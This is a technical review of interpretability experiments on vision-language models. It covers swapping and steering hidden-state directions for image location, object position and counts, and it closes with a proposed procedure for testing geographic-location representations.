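Locatelli and colleagues tried a version of this test on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They took two photos, a source and a target, and ranked the dimensions of the hidden state by the size of their weights in the location probe. They then replaced the highest-ranked dimensions of the source photo's state with those of the target photo's state, at the last input token after layer 1:

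$$\tilde h_{\text{source}} = h_{\text{source}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\text{rest}} + h_{\text{target}} \odot \mathbb{1}_{\text{top}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the vectors dimension by dimension. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is a vector of ones and zeros that selects the dimensions to take from each photo.

In the main example, the source image shows the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt and the target image shows the Trevi Fountain. After a swap of half the dimensions, the model wrote "The image depicts the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy". Other pairs worked less well. Swapping 40% of the dimensions made the model place Cologne Cathedral in Paris, but swapping the same share did not make it place the Eiffel Tower in Cologne. Longer answers often became repetitive or mixed the two places.

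For a larger test, the researchers paired each of 51 famous places with five targets, then removed the places that the model could not locate, which left 208 source-target pairs. A swap succeeded if the answer named the target's location and still contained the source's name. For comparison, the researchers swapped the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

| Share of dimensions | Target's location named, probe's / random | Source's name kept, probe's / random | Both, probe's / random |
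|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |
| 100% | 97% / 97% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |

The best success rate is about 23 of 208 pairs, compared with about 12 for random swaps. If the runs were independent, detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability would take roughly 480 pairs. When 70% of dimensions were swapped, the random swaps did better. The scores are lower bounds because they require exact text matches, so a single typo counts as a failure.

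The difference in how often the model named the target's location is more convincing, at 78% against 41% for random swaps. The dimensions that the probe weights most seem to matter more than random ones for the place the model names. They may also matter more for the rest of the description, since the source's name remained less often when they were swapped. Both kinds of swap replaced the same number of dimensions, but the comparison did not match the size of the change. If the probe's dimensions differ more between photos, that could explain part of the advantage.

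The bottom row of the table is puzzling because the model named the target's location in 97% of pairs. According to the equation, the swap affects only one token, after the first of 36 layers. The other image tokens still represent the source photo, and all the later layers can attend to them, so one would expect the model to recover the original location fairly often. The public code may show whether the swap covers more than one token.

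The experiment makes its edit after layer 1, so it can't test whether the model uses location information retained in late layers. The swap could also succeed if the model had passed the location on by the middle of the network.

### Adding a direction at a chosen layer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested many layers and several instructions. They asked ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quarter of a photo an object was in: A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) or D (bottom right). The property they studied is position in the image, but the method would work for geography too.

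For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the hidden states at the word that names the object, separately for each quarter. These averages are the centroids $C$. They then added a multiple of the difference between two centroids to the state at a chosen token:

$$h^{\ell} \leftarrow h^{\ell} + \alpha\left(C^{\ell}_{\text{target}} - C^{\ell}_{\text{source}}\right)$$

The source is the quarter of the photo that contains the object, and the target is one of the other three. The centroids always come from photos other than the one being changed. For the object word, $\alpha$ is 5.

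Their main measure is the share of trials in which the target's letter scores highest of the four after the intended change, minus the same share after a random change of equal length. A value of +0.156 means the target's letter scored highest 15.6 percentage points more often after the intended change.

The question stayed the same, and one of seven instructions followed it:

- "Let's think step by step."
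- Give a brief reason, then the letter.
- Give the letter first, then explain briefly.
- Think about it, then write "Final Answer" and the letter.
- Answer with only the letter.
- Look at the image, describe where the object is, then answer with only the letter.
- Look at the object, note its position relative to the centre, then answer with only the letter.

### The effect begins after the early layers

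With the letter-only instruction, changes at the object word had almost no effect when made in the earliest layers of any model. The effect peaked at layer 12 or 16 in the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and as late as layer 32 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Adding the vector for the wrong axis, or adding the right vector at an unrelated word, changed the result by about 0.03 at most.

Wang and Xu conclude that the model represents the position well before it uses it. They didn't measure decodability themselves, so their evidence for the first half of this claim comes from earlier work by Raphi Kang and colleagues. If the image comes before the text, as it usually does, information about the position has to reach the object word through attention. It may not have done so in the first few layers, in which case the difference between the centroids there would be mostly noise.

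The layer where the effect starts also depends on the photos. On questions from GQA, a different set of everyday photos, all four models with published layer-by-layer results showed an effect of about +0.08 at layer 4. By layer 20 of their 28 to 30 layers, the effect had almost disappeared at the object word in all four. A probe might still find the position at that word in the last third of the layers, but changing it there would hardly affect the answer.

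The effect also depends on the strength of the change. At $\alpha = 1$, the average difference between objects in two quarters, it was only +0.011 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and +0.017 in InternVL3-8B. Most of the reported effects therefore come from changes several times larger than those normally found between photos. These effects show that later layers can respond to the direction, but they are weaker evidence that the model relies on it.

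### "Think step by step" and the object word

The choice of instruction made a large difference. The table gives the effect at the object word, in the layer where the instruction to describe the object's position worked best.

| Model | Only the letter | Think step by step | Describe, then the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.169 | +0.081 | +0.136 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +0.089 | +0.006 | +0.117 |
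| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.158 | 0.000 | +0.103 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +0.114 | 0.000 | +0.153 |
| InternVL3-8B | +0.236 | 0.000 | +0.164 |
| InternVL3-14B | +0.097 | 0.000 | +0.117 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.178 | 0.000 | +0.092 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.097 | 0.000 | +0.064 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.081 | 0.000 | +0.022 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | +0.069 | 0.000 | +0.403 |

When Wang and Xu instead used the best layer for the step-by-step instruction, the effect stayed at or below 0.006 in eight of the ten models. It was +0.120 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and +0.042 in InternVL2.5-8B. The effect stayed positive in all ten models with the instruction to describe the object's position and with the similar instruction that mentions the centre.

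They attribute the difference to whether the instruction asks for abstract or visual reasoning. But both visual instructions also tell the model to answer with only the letter, unlike "Let's think step by step." After that instruction, the model normally begins with an explanation, so the scores of the four letters at that point may have little to do with its eventual answer. Testing "Think step by step, then answer with only the letter" at the object word would help separate the effect of the reasoning type from that of the answer format.

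The result for Janus also depends on the choice of layer. With the letter-only instruction, the effect for Janus reached +0.325 at layer 12, not far below the +0.403 in the table.

### What a zero can hide

A zero in this measure means the change didn't make the target's letter the top answer more often than a random change did. The letter's logit may still have risen. Suppose the correct letter has a logit of 3 and the target's letter has a logit of 1. A change that raises the target's letter to 1.4 still leaves it behind, so the measured effect is zero even though the information influenced the logit.

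In InternVL3-8B, for example, the change did not make the target rank first more often under the step-by-step instruction, but it raised the target's logit by 0.421 more than a random change did (95% confidence interval 0.341 to 0.501). Under the letter-only instruction, the gain was 1.850. The step-by-step instruction therefore weakened the influence at that point by about three-quarters but didn't remove it.

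Wang and Xu also checked whether they had measured too early. They let three models write out their reasoning and measured the effect just before each model gave its answer letter. At layer 16, the target's logit rose by 0.430 in LLaVA-OneVision, 0.309 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.538 in InternVL3-8B. In LLaVA-OneVision, the measure based on first-place rankings also recovered from zero to +0.125.

Tests on complete answers support the same conclusion. When LLaVA-OneVision could reason step by step, pushing it towards a wrong quarter lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 40.6%. The information at the object word therefore reached the final answer, although it did not reach the first word after the instruction.

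Janus showed the opposite pattern, with large effects on the next word but almost none on complete answers. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates text through a separate pathway. A simpler explanation may be that they tested complete answers with a change at layer 16, whereas the letter-only effect peaked at layer 12 and had fallen to +0.002 by layer 16 on the GQA photos.

They also found that removing one attention head in the last layer of InternVL3-8B increased the step-by-step effect by 0.063, and they suggest that this head helps block the information. But in that experiment the effect was already +0.095 before they removed the head, whereas it was zero in their main results for the same model and instruction. They found no comparable head in a similar search of LLaVA-OneVision.

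### The same direction at the final token

In several models, changes at the final token had their largest effect in later layers than changes at the object word. InternVL3-8B, which has 28 layers, shows this most clearly. These are its results on the GQA photos, with the same vectors at both tokens:

| Layer | Object word, only the letter | Final token, only the letter | Object word, step by step | Final token, step by step |
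|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.082 | +0.012 | 0.000 | +0.008 |
| 12 | +0.112 | +0.177 | 0.000 | +0.042 |
| 16 | +0.075 | +0.382 | 0.000 | +0.148 |
| 20 | +0.012 | +0.455 | −0.002 | +0.098 |
| 24 | +0.002 | +0.180 | 0.000 | +0.025 |

Wang and Xu call this relocation, and it fits attention knockout evidence that image information passes through the question to the final token. The table alone doesn't prove that the model copies the position from one token to the other, because the researchers inserted the vector at the final token themselves. A more direct test would be to change the object word's state at layer 12 and check whether the final token's state at layer 20 shifts in the same direction.

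The size of the effect also needs confirmation, because two of their tables give different values for InternVL3-8B's final token on the original photos, +0.461 and +0.004, with the same instruction and strength. Not all models show relocation. Janus had its effect at the object word, and the Gemma models showed little effect at the final token with the step-by-step and letter-only instructions.

The most relevant result on late-layer information comes from Qwen2.5-VL-32B. At its final token in layer 55 of 64, the effect was +0.431 when the instruction asked for a "Final Answer" but only +0.019 when it asked for just the letter. The effect of the same kind of change in a late layer can therefore depend heavily on the instruction. This dependence isn't general, since in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the effect after the last layer was about +0.8 with all five instructions tested.

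The result also depends on the property being tested. For an object's colour, the step-by-step instruction removed the effect at the object word in all ten models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Nobody has yet run this test for geographic location, and these results are not a firm basis for predicting which pattern it would follow.

### When a readable count begins to matter

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the final token using pairs of images in which an edit changes the correct answer. For example, one image might show an ordinary ostrich and the other an ostrich with three legs, with the same question about the number of legs for both.

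Across 197 pairs of ordinary and edited images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the familiar number for the edited image too.

The team trained a small neural network, called a probe, at each layer to predict the count from the final token. Among cases where the model gave the familiar number, the probe assigned more than 50% probability to the correct number at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. These figures include only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new photos. In later layers, the familiar number became dominant.

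The test compares two changes for each pair to find out when the count that a probe can read begins to affect the model's answer. The internal change is how far the edit moves the probe's prediction from the familiar number towards the correct one. The output change is how far the edit moves the model's logits in the same direction. If the model uses what the probe reads, pairs with a larger internal change should also have a larger output change.

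In layers 12 to 23, counting from 0, an increase of one standard deviation in the internal change was associated with an output change of 0.123 logits. In layers 24 to 35, the associated output change was 0.876 logits. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6 showed the same late rise, beginning at about 59% and 77% of their depth, respectively.

Part of this rise is unavoidable, because the last state completely determines the logits and a good probe close to the output has to agree with them. Probe accuracy also rose sharply after layer 16, so weak probes may explain some of the low values just before that layer.

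Zhou and colleagues therefore also intervened on the 3B model. They ran it on the ordinary image and replaced the final token's state after one layer with its state from the run on the edited image. They then measured how far the logits moved towards the edited image's correct count.

| Place of the replacement | Average shift in logits |
|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 |
| After the attention step of layer 27 | 0.227 |
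| After all of layer 27 | 0.223 |
| After the last layer | 0.301 |

Replacing the state after the last layer exactly reproduces the model's output for the edited image, so 0.301 is the whole difference between the two runs. Replacing the state before layer 27 produces about 22% of that difference, and replacing the state after layer 27 produces about 74%. A single attention step, about three-quarters of the way through the network, adds more than half of the difference.

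Attention in layer 27 brings information from other tokens to the final token. If the researcher replaces the final token's state before that layer, the attention still draws on the tokens of the ordinary image, which probably explains why the earlier replacements had so little effect. A probe can therefore find the count at the final token even when the model relies mainly on information that arrives there later.

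The total difference is also small, at 0.301 logits, as expected for a model that usually gives the same answer to both images.

In a simpler test that doesn't touch the hidden states, they blurred images from twelve benchmarks in steps, until the outlines of objects were unrecognisable. Between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step. A geolocation study could begin with the same check. If the model still names the right country for a street photo after heavy blurring, it didn't need the road markings and signs to answer.

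### A stronger signal can win

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a stronger signal can outweigh the information in an instruction. It studies world action models, which control a robot by predicting both the upcoming video frames and the robot's movements. These models often reach for the object they handled in training, even when the instruction names another one.

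One study compared a model that ignored instructions with a version trained further to follow them. Linear probes were used to predict, from the image tokens, which object the instruction named. Averaged over all layers, their accuracy was 51.5% in the original model and 77.5% in the retrained one, compared with 50% for guessing. The original model's image tokens therefore contained only faint information about which object was named.

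Ji and colleagues propose that the tokens of the named object carry an instruction signal $I$, that the tokens of the habitual object carry a competing signal, and that the stronger one determines the movement. To isolate $I$, they used two instructions for the same scene, one naming object A and the other naming object B. If $x_{A,B}$ is the state at object B when the instruction names A, then

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_{A,A} - x_{A,B}) - (x_{B,A} - x_{B,B})\right]$$

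The subtraction cancels the appearance of the objects and the habitual signal, because neither depends on the instruction.

Amplifying $I$ at the named object, without any training, raised the share of successful attempts from 3.8% to 53.0%. Shifting the habitual signal to the named object raised it to 50.8%. The model could evidently act on the instruction signal once it was strong enough, so it would be misleading to call that information "unused".

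Geolocation has similar conflicts. A photo of the half-size Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas contains evidence of Nevada, but the tower's shape strongly suggests Paris. If the model answers "Paris" while a probe detects Nevada, the signal for the correct location may just be weaker than the signal for Paris.

### A procedure for geographic location

The following steps adapt these methods to a model that receives the image first.

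1. **Choose the photos and the question.** Use street photos from two countries, such as Japan and Peru, that the model usually places correctly, with similar scenes from both. Ask "Which country is this photo from?" and write the beginning of the answer, "This photo was taken in". The next word is then the country, which avoids measuring too early.

2. **Choose the token.** Change the last token of this unfinished sentence, and fit the probe to the same token. The image tokens are a poor place to test the instruction's effect, because a later question can't change them.

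3. **Choose the layers.** Change one layer at a time, from the middle of the network to the last layer but one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that means layers 14 to 27. Pay most attention to the late layers where the probe scores higher with the location question than with an off-topic one. Leave out the last layer, because any vector that raises the output score for "Japan" will change the answer there, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

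4. **Compute the vector.** Subtract the average state for Peru from the average for Japan, using separate photos but the same token, layer and question. Add this vector to the states of Peruvian photos at its natural length, then at two and five times that length. An effect at natural length is better evidence of normal use, while one that appears only at greater lengths may mean that another signal outweighs the location.

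5. **Compare with other changes.** Use several random vectors of the same length. Also use the difference between two scene categories, such as beaches and streets, scaled to that length. If it moves answers from Peru to Japan just as often, the effect isn't specific to geography.

6. **Measure the answer in three ways.** Record the change in the logit of "Japan" minus the logit of "Peru", the share of answers that switch to Japan, and the complete answers. The logits can reveal an influence too small to change the word.

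7. **Try the vector from another question.** Compute the same difference between Japan and Peru while the model answers "Is this photo in focus?", with an unfinished answer that ends in the same word, such as "This photo was taken in" before "focus". Then add it while the model answers the location question. If the answer moves to Japan, the late layers kept the location in a usable form even though nobody had asked for it. If only the vector from the location question works, it may mostly represent the country name that the model is about to write.

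8. **Remove the information as well.** Adding a vector tests whether the model can respond to it, and removing it tests whether the model needs it. With $v$ as the vector scaled to length one and $m$ as the average state for both countries, the change is

$$h \leftarrow h - \left[(h - m)\cdot v\right] v$$

If the model then confuses the two countries more often than after the removal of a random direction, it was relying on the information at that token. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model may have used a copy of the information from another token in a later layer. Removing the direction at all text tokens and in several neighbouring layers makes this less likely.
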